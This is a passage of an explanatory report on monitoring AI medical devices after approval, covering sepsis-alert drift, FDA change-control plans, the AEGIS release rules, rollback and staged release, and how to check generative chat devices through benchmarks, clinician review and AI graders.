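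The balance would differ for a device whose errors can injure patients directly, such as software that recommends ventilator settings. It also depends on how long a repair takes, because a hospital can manage without alerts for a day more easily than for six months.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback | New FDA submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | The change is small or the evidence is thin | Any harm continues | No |
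| Changing the threshold | The model still ranks patients well | Fewer missed cases mean more false alerts, or the reverse | Probably, unless the plan or the authorized device allows it |
| Recalibrating | Risks are consistently too high or too low | Does not improve ranking | Probably, unless the plan covers it |
| Retraining | Inputs now relate differently to the outcome | Slow, and can introduce new faults | No, if the manufacturer follows the PCCP |
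| Rollback | The update caused the decline | Does not help if the hospital has changed | Probably not, if the plan provides for it |
| Withdrawal | The device does more harm than good | Patients also lose the correct alerts | No, though it may count as a recall |

Setting a new threshold is often the quickest fix. In the Scottish breast-screening tests, using a separate threshold for each of the two versions of the machines' software removed much of the excess in recalls.

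Recalibration is nearly as simple, but successful treatment can make a good model appear to overestimate risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with predictions of low blood pressure in sepsis patients. If a team lowered the risk estimates to match the outcomes of treated patients, the model would stop giving warnings that had been working.

### Who can act, and when FDA must review the change

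ECRI's Marcus Schabacker told the Las Vegas conference that hospitals should decide who has authority over a device before they introduce it. Health Data Management lists three decisions that someone must be responsible for: overriding the device for an immediate problem, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Drills can test whether the arrangement works. Someone with the authority to suspend the device should probably be on duty at all hours, since a committee that meets monthly could leave a dangerous device running for weeks. Restoring the device can wait for a committee and for better evidence.

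A hospital can stop using a device at any time, but only the manufacturer can retrain it, and usually only the manufacturer can roll it back. Ardic and Dinc recommend a written division of responsibilities between hospital and vendor, and a monitoring dashboard that ties each measure to an action agreed in advance. The purchase contract could also set a deadline for the manufacturer to respond.

Whether a repair needs a new submission depends largely on what the PCCP covers. The invented plan leaves the alert threshold unchanged, so lowering it for every hospital would probably need a submission. The plan also sends one version to all hospitals, so rolling back even one hospital might depart from it. Manufacturers' plans would be better if they included emergency thresholds and local rollback. Without them, a hospital with an urgent problem may have to choose between a faulty device and none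 while FDA reviews the repair.

### Why rollback can fail

Rollback reverses a change in the model, so it works when the update caused the decline. When sepsis became half as common at the hypothetical hospital, the positive predictive value fell from 30% to 17%. Rolling back to an earlier version with the same sensitivity and specificity would not have restored it.

An older version can also perform worse under new conditions. Suppose the laboratory replaced its analyzer in the week of the update, and specificity then fell from 90% to 88%. The manufacturer trained the new version partly on data from hospitals already using the new analyzer, but trained the old version entirely on data from the previous analyzer. On current patients, the old version's specificity is only 86%. Rolling back would raise false alerts from 1,140 to 1,330 a month, and the team might attribute the increase to further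 deterioration rather than to the rollback.

In most of the documented failures, rollback would not have been an option because the model had never changed. The surge in Epic alerts during COVID-19 came from a change in patients. Reversing the upgrade to the Scottish mammography machines might have restored Mia's recall rates, but Mia's manufacturer could not make that decision.

### How AEGIS makes release decisions

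AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues published in October 2026, turns decisions like these into fixed rules. It separately checks whether a new version is fit for release and whether the version in use is still safe. In its sepsis test, it scored each new version on the same 4,067 intensive care patients, whose records the researchers kept out of training. It also calculated a drift score for each new batch of patients, defined as the share of 34 inputs whose distribution had changed significantly according to Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.

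The rules lead to one of four release decisions, and AEGIS checks them in this order:

1. **Reject** if sensitivity is below 65%.
2. **Clinical review**, meaning that people must examine the version, if sensitivity is below 66%, if specificity is below 60%, or if sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version.
3. **Conditional approval**, meaning release with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or there are concerns about matters such as fairness.
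4. **Approve** otherwise.

The separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 65%, or more than a set tolerance of two to three points below its score on the fixed test set. It also goes off if the drift score is above 0.90.

The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3% and a specificity of 93.3%. The next five versions, retrained on more patients from the same hospital, all passed with a drift score of zero. For iterations 6 to 10, the researchers designed batches to produce particular decisions.

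| Iteration | New batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.00 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted inputs | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.03 | Approve |
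| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted inputs and diagnoses | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

The separate alarm was useful in iteration 8, when 100 distorted records were too few to damage the retrained model but the version in use performed badly on them. A system with only one output could not have both approved the new version and warned about the old one. The researchers also tried the 65% floor alone, which caught only the severe failure in iteration 10.

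Iteration 8 also shows a weakness, because AEGIS approved it even though its sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first version's, a larger drop than the 2.1 points that sent iteration 7 to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the full system defers the comparison with the first version when the version in use is performing poorly, since that strengthens the case for replacing it. But AEGIS tested the new version on the fixed test set, which contained none of the distorted data, so the approval was no evidence that the new version would handle such data any better.

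The decision on iteration 7 was close. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training set, a 2.1-point drop represents only seven or eight patients. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the patients, AEGIS reached the same decision only 59% of the time.

Another possible remedy, besides rejection, is to reset the alert threshold. The AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.92 in all five iterations, even when sensitivity fell to 42.8%. The retrained models still ranked patients well, but the procedure that used the training data to set the threshold had chosen a poor value. In iteration 10, a new threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost sensitivity. AEGIS does not consider this option.

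Rejecting a version does not remove bad data from the training pool. In the sepsis test, every batch joined the pool even if the model was rejected, so after iteration 10 more than half of the pool came from the corrupted batch, and the next version would have learned from those records. A hospital or manufacturer using such a system would need to quarantine a suspicious batch as well as reject the model.

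Clinical review could also conflict with a PCCP. If the plan makes the 1.5-point limit an acceptance criterion, reviewers who prefer the new version cannot waive it. The plan would have to state in advance what reviewers may approve and on what evidence.

### Drift detection at a second hospital

The researchers engineered the scenarios, so iterations 6 to 10 mainly show that the rules work as written. A better test of the drift score used real patients from a second hospital. For each batch size, Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches from the first hospital and 100 from the second, and compared the batches with reference patients from the first hospital.

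| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Second-hospital batches scoring above 0.30 | Average score, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.54 |

When batches held 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, but none reached the 0.30 threshold. Small hospitals would need a lower threshold or would have to combine several batches. No batch from the first hospital crossed 0.30, but with 100 batches of each size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%.

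The average score rises with batch size even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, because larger samples make smaller differences significant. The same shift would therefore count as no drift in a batch of 100 and as minor drift in a batch of 500. In a much larger batch, it might score between 0.70 and 0.90, where the release rules require neither conditional approval nor an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap deliberately to stop the system from switching back and forth between the two responses, but it means a moderate shift can get more scrutiny than a large one.

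The AEGIS paper describes all its thresholds as illustrative and says that a manufacturer would have to derive its own from a formal risk analysis. The drift score is calculated for one input at a time and detects only covariate shift. AEGIS can detect concept drift only indirectly, when confirmed diagnoses show that the version in use has become less accurate. The sepsis model used data from each patient's entire intensive care stay, so it was not predicting sepsis in advance as a real alert would.

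### What retraining gains

Regular retraining helps in some settings. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on six years of past emergency department records. The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Retraining every three months instead of six did not improve AUROC, and each extra update was another chance to introduce a fault.

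Calibration improved more clearly with retraining in a children's emergency department, where *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found an average calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. Both studies replayed past records, so nobody acted on the predictions, and the results exclude any effect of the model on its own training data. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, so manufacturers have little guidance when they choose a schedule.

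### Small losses that add up

Updates can also cause decline through small permitted losses. If each update may perform one point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lose ten points. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only need to be "not much worse" than the previous one.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem with a stricter rule. A new version could lose up to five points of sensitivity or specificity, but it had to improve on the other measure. The simulated manufacturer proposed versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching measures each time. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and ten approved updates would lower both by 6.25. When the rule compared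 each version only with the last approved one, bio-creep occurred consistently.

Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss. One of FDA's hypothetical examples requires a patient monitor's sensitivity to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. But this rule does not protect improvements. If retraining raises the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 88%, the next version could fall to 79% and still be within one point of the original. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, proposed versions first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing them only with the original gave the worst results, hardly better than approving everything.

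The proposed remedy is to test each new version against every version approved so far, which protects both the starting level of performance and later gains, and to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a given period. These policies prevented bio-creep and still approved most useful updates. But they were somewhat slower to approve improvements, and in the second simulation, comparing each new version only with the last one gave the best average performance. The policies also assume that the patient population stays roughly constant.

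In the brain-tumor test of AEGIS, the number of updates that would pass depends on which score they are compared with. The software outlined tumors on MRI scans, and the researchers scored the overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 1. The score peaked at 0.742, and the next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. Afdideh and colleagues calculated that if each version could score up to 0.019 below the last approved one, all five would pass, for a total loss of 0.044. If each could score up to 0.019 below a fixed score of 0.742, only the first would pass. AEGIS allowed no loss in this test and rejected all five.

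However, a fixed test set may not represent current patients. The declining scores came from patients scanned after treatment, while the manufacturer's hypothetical new data came from patients scanned before surgery. The rejected versions scored 0.90 or higher on incoming batches of pre-surgery scans. Whether rejecting them was right depends on which patients the device is for. A manufacturer should keep the original version fixed as a reference but run it on scans from both current and earlier patients.

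Small allowances also require large test sets. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive and disagree on one septic patient in ten. The manufacturer would need about 6,200 septic patients to have an 80% chance of showing, with the usual confidence, that the new version is at most one percentage point less sensitive. That is more than a year of cases at the hypothetical hospital. A plan with a one-point allowance and a few hundred test cases therefore offers little protection.

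### Retraining on outcomes the alerts have changed

The treatment that distorts measured accuracy can also spoil the data for the next version. Suppose the sepsis alert gives every flagged patient a risk of 30%, and its threshold is 20%. Treatment prevents half of the expected cases, so only about 15% of flagged patients have sepsis recorded. A model retrained on these records assigns a risk of 15% to the same warning signs and stops flagging those patients, who then lose the early treatment that had lowered their recorded rate of sepsis.

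Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated this problem with intensive care records. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes the models as victims of their own success. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes the three scenarios:

- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
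- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it after a kidney-injury model had been in use.
- When both models were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The ranges reflect different assumptions about how often doctors followed the predictions and how well treatment worked. If the hypothetical sepsis alert lost 9% of its specificity, falling from 90% to about 82%, false alerts would rise from 950 a month to about 1,700. The second and third scenarios are especially difficult for manufacturers, who may not know which other companies' models a hospital uses.

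A fixed reference version does not solve this problem if the test data come from the same treated patients. The original sepsis alert would appear to overestimate risk, while the retrained one would match the recorded outcomes. The retrained version could therefore score better on the release test even though it underestimates the risk patients face without treatment. The manufacturer needs test patients whose care the alerts did not affect, such as patients at hospitals that have not yet adopted the device or a group without alerts. At a minimum, the hospital should record who received an alert and what staff did about it, so that the manufacturer can identify the affected records before retraining.

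### Running the new version silently

Before a new version goes live, a hospital can run it silently while staff continue to see alerts from the old one. To compare the two, reviewers need to read only the charts on which the versions disagree, since patients flagged by both or by neither don't affect the comparison.

Suppose that in one month the new version alone flags 250 patients, of whom 15 have sepsis, and the old version alone flags 150, of whom 25 have sepsis. The new version catches ten fewer cases and raises 110 more false alerts. The hospital can establish this by reading the charts of those 400 patients, out of 10,000 in total.

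Treatment can reverse the result. Staff respond to the old version's alerts, so if treatment prevents half of those 25 cases, reviewers find only 12 or 13. The new version then appears to catch two or three more cases than the old one. Briefly showing staff both versions' alerts would treat the two groups alike, but it would add 250 alerts a month, and the plan would have to allow it.

Afdideh and colleagues propose keeping earlier versions running silently after a release, in "shadow" mode, and watching for a sudden rise in disagreement with the current version. They intend this to detect deliberate data tampering and have not yet tested it. A shadow version would also show quickly whether rollback was likely to help.

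### Releasing the new version in stages

A silent run cannot show how staff will react to different alerts, so the manufacturer can then release the version to a few hospitals. Ardic and Dinc consider limited first deployments and local readiness checks well suited to PCCPs, particularly where performance depends on a site's equipment.

Staging an update limits harm mainly because outcomes arrive late. Suppose 50 hospitals like the hypothetical one use the sepsis alert, each confirms 25 septic cases a month, and each confirmation takes three weeks. An update then lowers sensitivity from 80% to 65%. If all 50 switch at once and pool their results, enough cases for a CUSUM alarm occur within about a day, but the device misses about 2,700 extra cases before the results arrive. If only five hospitals switch, collecting enough cases takes about nine days, and the device misses about 375 extra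 cases.

The first hospitals to receive an update should differ in their patients and equipment. Five university hospitals with the same laboratory analyzer could all report good results for a version that fails on another analyzer. Choosing the first hospitals at random from each type of hospital would also allow a fairer comparison with those still using the old version.

While two versions are in use, every alert and incident report needs a version number so that the manufacturer can separate their results. FDA asks manufacturers how they will show version information, how they will track adverse events for different updates, and whether users can opt out of an update. Opting out protects a hospital that distrusts a new version, but it can leave the manufacturer monitoring several old versions for years, each with fewer patients, which makes a decline harder to detect.

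## Monitoring devices built on generative models

Reviewers can score the sepsis alert by comparing the patients it flagged with the patients who had sepsis. Generative AI creates text, images or sound, which are harder to score. Suppose the invented hospital also gives patients recovering from sepsis a chat device that answers written questions about their symptoms and medicines, and that it sends 20,000 answers a month.

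A patient who writes that they feel shivery and their heart is racing could get many good replies, so reviewers have no single right answer to compare with. A reply can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the advice to call an ambulance. The same question may get a different answer tomorrow, because the model generates text partly at random. Patients can ask about things the manufacturer never tested. The manufacturer has probably built the device on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that another company owns and can alter.

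### FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on these problems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, and FDA states that it proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas about monitoring may need new powers. Formal rules could be years away, as they were after FDA's 2019 discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

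Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account of the FDA paper, lists three options for monitoring. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks the device passed before approval, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift. FDA also asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before approval. FDA's paper poses 26 questions, and RAPS reports that by November the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

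### Repeating the benchmarks

A benchmark here is a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. FDA suggests ten areas to test, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended use, gets doses right and answers consistently when a question is reworded. The test covers the finished device, not the foundation model alone. The manufacturer repeats the test by putting the same questions to the device now in use and applying the same pass marks.

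This makes sense for the chat device because its parts can change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the model, its standing instructions (prompts), the way it retrieves documents, and its safety filters. Doing this would be pointless for a locked sepsis model, which always gives the same output for the same record.

Random variation complicates the comparison. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the device always answers 800 of them correctly and answers each of the other 200 correctly half the time. Its average score is 90%, but the scores from two runs of the unchanged device will differ by a percentage point or more about a third of the time. Averaging several runs reduces this noise.

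Repeated runs matter even more for questions where one wrong answer could kill someone. If the device fails to send a patient with chest pain to the emergency department one time in 20, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time, and 20 runs will still miss it 36% of the time.

FDA names contamination, saturation and unrepresentative questions as weaknesses of public benchmarks. Contamination occurs when the questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a device's accuracy is 85% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and the vendor then trains a new version on text that includes 300 of them. The new version gets 98% of those right, but its accuracy on the questions it has not seen falls to 82%. Its overall score rises to 86.8%, so the device seems to have improved although it has become worse. Keeping the questions private helps, but running them on a vendor's servers discloses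 them to the vendor, so the contract should forbid training on them.

A test is saturated when it has become too easy. Once the device gets 990 questions right, a version that handles difficult cases worse may score the same, because the test contains so few of them. The manufacturer can add harder questions, but the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones unless it runs both sets for a while.

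Even a private and difficult benchmark can become outdated, like any fixed test set, for instance when patients start asking about a newly released drug.

The right pass mark is also unclear. Where no single answer is correct, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Lenz objects that FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should set the design requirements from which pass marks normally come. She argues that FDA should address this before discussing testing methods.

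### Reviewing a sample of real answers

Clinician review covers the questions patients actually ask. The manufacturer or hospital draws a random sample of conversations, and clinicians with no stake in the product score them against written criteria. They should read whole conversations because, as FDA notes, a chat can begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do.

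The difficulty is that serious errors may be rare. If a fraction *h* of answers is harmful and reviewers read *n* answers chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the chat device sends 20 harmful answers a month. A review of 300 answers has only a 26% chance of including any of them.

| Answers reviewed | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
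|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Finding no harmful answers in a sample of 300 is therefore good evidence only that fewer than about one answer in 100 is harmful. The chat device could still give nearly 200 harmful answers a month. The table also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful answer they read. If they recognize 70%, the 26% chance falls to 19%.

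Detecting a change requires reading even more answers. If the team knows the normal rate is one in 1,000, it would need to review about 9,000 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled. At 300 answers a month, that would take two and a half years. Even that pace would take 25 hours of clinicians' time a month if each answer takes five minutes to review.

Reviewers can find more harmful answers by concentrating on risky ones, as they can with patients who score just below the sepsis threshold. Suppose simple rules, such as looking for drug doses or mentions of chest pain, pick out 1,000 answers a month that contain 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewing 150 answers from that group and 150 from the rest raises the chance of finding at least one harmful answer from 26% to 91%. The team still needs the 150 from the rest, because a new kind of failure may not match the rules.

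Reviewers also disagree, and the usual measure, the percentage of answers on which they agree, can obscure this. If two clinicians each mark three of the 300 answers as harmful but choose different ones, they agree on 98% of the answers even though they agree on none of the harmful ones. A third clinician can settle such cases. Including some answers that earlier reviewers scored would show whether scoring has become stricter or more lenient.

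### Watching for drift in text

Drift monitoring is faster because it can use every conversation without a clinician having to judge any of them. Digital Health Insights reports that FDA attributes drift in generative models to changes in patients, the data environment or the underlying model. The image tests described earlier also work for text once a neural network has turned each message into a list of numbers. They could show, for example, that patients have begun asking about something new.

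Counting the device's recommendations is simpler and probably more useful. Suppose the chat device normally tells 4% of patients to seek emergency care, or about 187 a week, and the figure rises to 6%, or 280, after an update. A weekly control chart with limits three standard deviations from normal would raise an alarm at about 227, so it would probably detect the change in the first week.

The alarm would not show whether the new advice was worse, since the device may have become too cautious or more patients may be seriously ill. Hall Render reports that FDA is considering both the delayed treatment caused by sending too few patients to emergency care and the needless anxiety and crowding caused by sending too many. Clinicians would have to read some of the extra referrals to find out whether they were warranted.

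Drift monitoring is weakest when an answer is wrong in one small detail. If an answer gives a dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5, only one character changes, and the answer's length, topic and tone stay the same. A separate check that compares every dose in an answer with the patient's prescription would be much better at catching such errors.

### Automated supervisors

The obvious way to review all 20,000 answers is to have another AI model read them. FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, but recognizes that someone would have to evaluate those agents too.

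An AI grader could help clinicians find many more harmful answers for the same amount of reading. Suppose the grader flags 80% of harmful answers and 2% of acceptable ones, and sends clinicians 416 answers a month, 16 of them harmful. If the clinicians instead read 416 answers chosen at random, they would find fewer than one harmful answer on average.

That calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the device's. Suppose that ten of the 20 harmful answers recommend a dose from an outdated guideline for patients with weak kidneys, and the grader learned from the same guideline. It approves all ten and catches eight of the others. The number of flagged answers falls only from 416 to 408, so the team has no reason to suspect a problem. Checking a random sample of 300 approved answers by hand would not help much, because it would have only a 17% chance of including any of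 the 12 harmful answers that the grader missed.

Before approval, FDA would want the experts who score a device's answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that this would still apply when the expert is an AI model. It seems sensible to require the same of a supervisor in live use. However, models from different companies could still make similar errors, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

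Innolitics favors AI graders and sells services for building them. In 2024 it proposed to FDA that engineers and radiologists audit a grader, with a target acceptance rate above 95%, and that a second AI model check the first. That target may be adequate for common findings but is little help in detecting rare harm. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time.

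The team needs to measure how many harmful answers the grader catches, which it can do using answers that clinicians have deliberately made harmful. If the grader catches 80 of 100, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should include outdated advice and omissions as well as obvious blunders. The team should repeat the test whenever the grader changes, since a new version can suddenly make the device appear better or worse.

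Using several graders adds less protection than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three graders that each miss 20% of harmful answers will miss about 10% if their errors are independent. But if all three learned the outdated kidney guideline, the vote will still approve those ten answers.

### Updates the device maker did not choose

A PCCP assumes that the manufacturer decides when to change its device. If the chat device sends each question to a foundation model on a vendor's servers, the vendor can change the model, and the manufacturer may find out afterward from its own monitoring or from complaints. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms.

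In the contract, the manufacturer can require the vendor to keep a named version available, give notice before changing it, and describe the changes. Hall Render also recommends audit rights and a plan for what happens if the service fails. Staying on a fixed version gives the manufacturer time to test the next one, but only until the vendor retires the old one. After that, the manufacturer cannot roll back and must accept the new version, move to another vendor, or withdraw the device.

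The manufacturer can use that time to run both versions silently on the same recent questions. With the sepsis alert, reviewers only had to read the charts where the two versions disagreed. Two versions of the chat device will word almost every answer differently, so the team first has to define which disagreements matter, such as one version advising a patient to wait and the other telling them to call an ambulance.

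A vendor might also change the model without notice. In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect this. Nightly runs would quickly detect large changes, such as a four-point drop on the 1,000-question benchmark, which would stand out after one night. A CUSUM chart set to give a false alarm about once every two and a half years would take about ten nights to detect a drop of 0.7 points. But the chart would miss a change that affected only topics outside the benchmark.

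Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the controls FDA is considering range from a record in the manufacturer's files to FDA authorization before the change. Prior authorization would work only if the manufacturer could keep the old version running while FDA reviewed the new one. A PCCP might cover some vendor updates, but FDA acknowledges that changes to generative devices can be hard to specify in advance. A manufacturer cannot describe a modification in detail if the vendor has not told it what will change. Lenz adds that under the current quality rules a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change.

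FDA has also suggested that vendors could voluntarily give it confidential files on their foundation models, which device makers could cite in their submissions. The files might describe the training data, known failures, and commitments to announce updates. Filing them would not authorize the model for medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. Vendors may see little benefit in taking part, and FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose".

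A vendor adds one more party to the dispute over who should monitor. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to hold technology companies responsible, much as hospitals argued for other AI devices. Their case is somewhat stronger for generative devices because a company that runs a chat service often has the conversations on its own servers, though it still depends on hospitals for data on patients' outcomes.

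### UpDoc and the products that may follow

Accounts conflict on whether FDA has authorized a generative device. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that it had not. But in December 2025, FDA had cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their doctor. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

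The disagreement may be about definitions. In UpDoc, a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the doses. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record classes the app as a drug dose calculator. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The health department may not consider the conversation integral, though that is hard to accept because patients use the app by talking to it.

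FDA cleared a PCCP along with UpDoc, but that alone does not show that anyone regularly measures how the app performs in use.

UpDoc's design should make monitoring easier. A dose calculation has a right answer, so ordinary software tests can check it. If the language model also records what patients report, the main risk is that it records the wrong number, such as a blood sugar of 160 when the patient said 60. The manufacturer could check a sample of recorded values against the patients' glucose meters, without asking clinicians to judge prose.

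Other products will be harder to monitor. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has granted breakthrough status, meant to speed up development and review, to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. An FDA pilot program that lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorization includes Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone. A therapy call has no equivalent of a meter reading to check the agent against. For drafted reports, the manufacturer could count how often radiologists correct the text before signing it, at almost no cost. But a tired radiologist who signs drafts without reading them closely would make the device look more accurate than it is.

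## Whether monitoring can replace evidence gathered before approval

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices in return for closer monitoring after release. Covington, a law firm that advises companies, takes this as a sign that the agency may move some checks from before approval to after. Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, suggests that FDA might then do the same for other kinds of device, including the sepsis alert.

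Lenz notes that FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows the agency to authorize a device while questions about effectiveness remain, if those questions can be resolved with later data. In Lenz's experience, though, the agency has been "reluctant" to do this. The pilot program that includes Limbic's therapy agent goes further by waiving prior authorization while companies collect data.

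### The case for the trade

A premarket study tests one version of a device in one group of patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, want many more trials, but they accept that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. If the manufacturer of the sepsis alert retrains it every quarter, the results of a two-year trial would describe a version eight releases old.

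Some failures appear only in use. No premarket study could have included the first wave of COVID-19 or the upgrade to the Scottish mammography machines, because neither had happened yet. MedTech Dive reports that FDA thinks generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

Finally, delay can harm patients. At the invented hospital, treatment prompted by the sepsis alert prevents 200 cases a month, so waiting a year for a trial would result in 2,400 avoidable cases. This is a serious argument, but it assumes the benefit that the trial would test. If the alert does not help, waiting does patients no harm and spares staff thousands of false alarms.

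Monitoring can make up for missing evidence only if the failure is visible in the data, someone sees it in time, someone acts on it, and the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

### How much evidence there is to give up

Manufacturers of most AI devices already provide little clinical evidence before approval. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered trial. Twelve of the trials had results in the registry, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured accuracy or another stand-in for health.

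The shortage is worst in radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Most of the trials were also small, and nine had fewer than 100 participants. A trial of that size could easily miss a 15-point loss in a group that makes up 4% of patients. Only nine of the trials reported results for any subgroup.

The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links in FDA's summaries of the devices, so they could have missed a trial that began after authorization. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may be no better tested. But other studies also found limited testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only six of 691 AI devices were supported by a randomized trial. Fewer than half had a reported sample size, and the median was 300. *FDA-Cleared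 Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 23% of the devices in that specialty had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to earlier products.

FDA should probably wait until monitoring is in place before it asks for even less evidence prior to approval. The agency already accepts a great deal of uncertainty and gets little monitoring in return, since few AI devices have a surveillance plan and many hospitals do not test their models. Supporters of trading evidence for monitoring could say that FDA would give up very little because the evidence is already thin, but if that is the reason to rely on monitoring, the monitoring should exist first.

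### Benefits and rare harms that monitoring can miss

Ordinary monitoring measures how accurate a device is, but an accurate device may still not help patients. Finding out whether the sepsis alert helps requires comparing how patients do with it and without it, which a randomized trial does directly.

Such a trial doesn't have to be slow. Suppose one septic patient in five dies, and the alert lowers the share of patients who develop sepsis from 5% to 3%. Deaths would fall from 100 to 60 per 10,000 patients. A trial would need about 15,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and the invented hospital admits that many in about seven weeks. A real trial would probably have to be larger, because doctors who see alerts for some patients may treat the others differently. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals avoids that problem but requires more patients.

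Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on past records before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterward. Because the largest trials come after clearance, this plan also substitutes later evidence for some of the evidence that could be gathered beforehand. If the sepsis trial had 1,000 patients in each group, about ten deaths would be expected without the alert and six with it, far too few to show whether the alert reduces deaths.

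Monitoring has a clearer advantage for rare harms, because a device on sale soon has far more uses than any study. If reviewers find no harmful event in *n* independent uses, the 95% upper limit on its rate, *h*, is the rate at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

*h* ≈ 3 / *n*

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses, and someone must recognize every harmful event among them. If reviewers recognize only 70% of harmful events, the number of uses needed rises to about 43,000. If the team relies on staff reports and staff report one in ten, it rises to 300,000.

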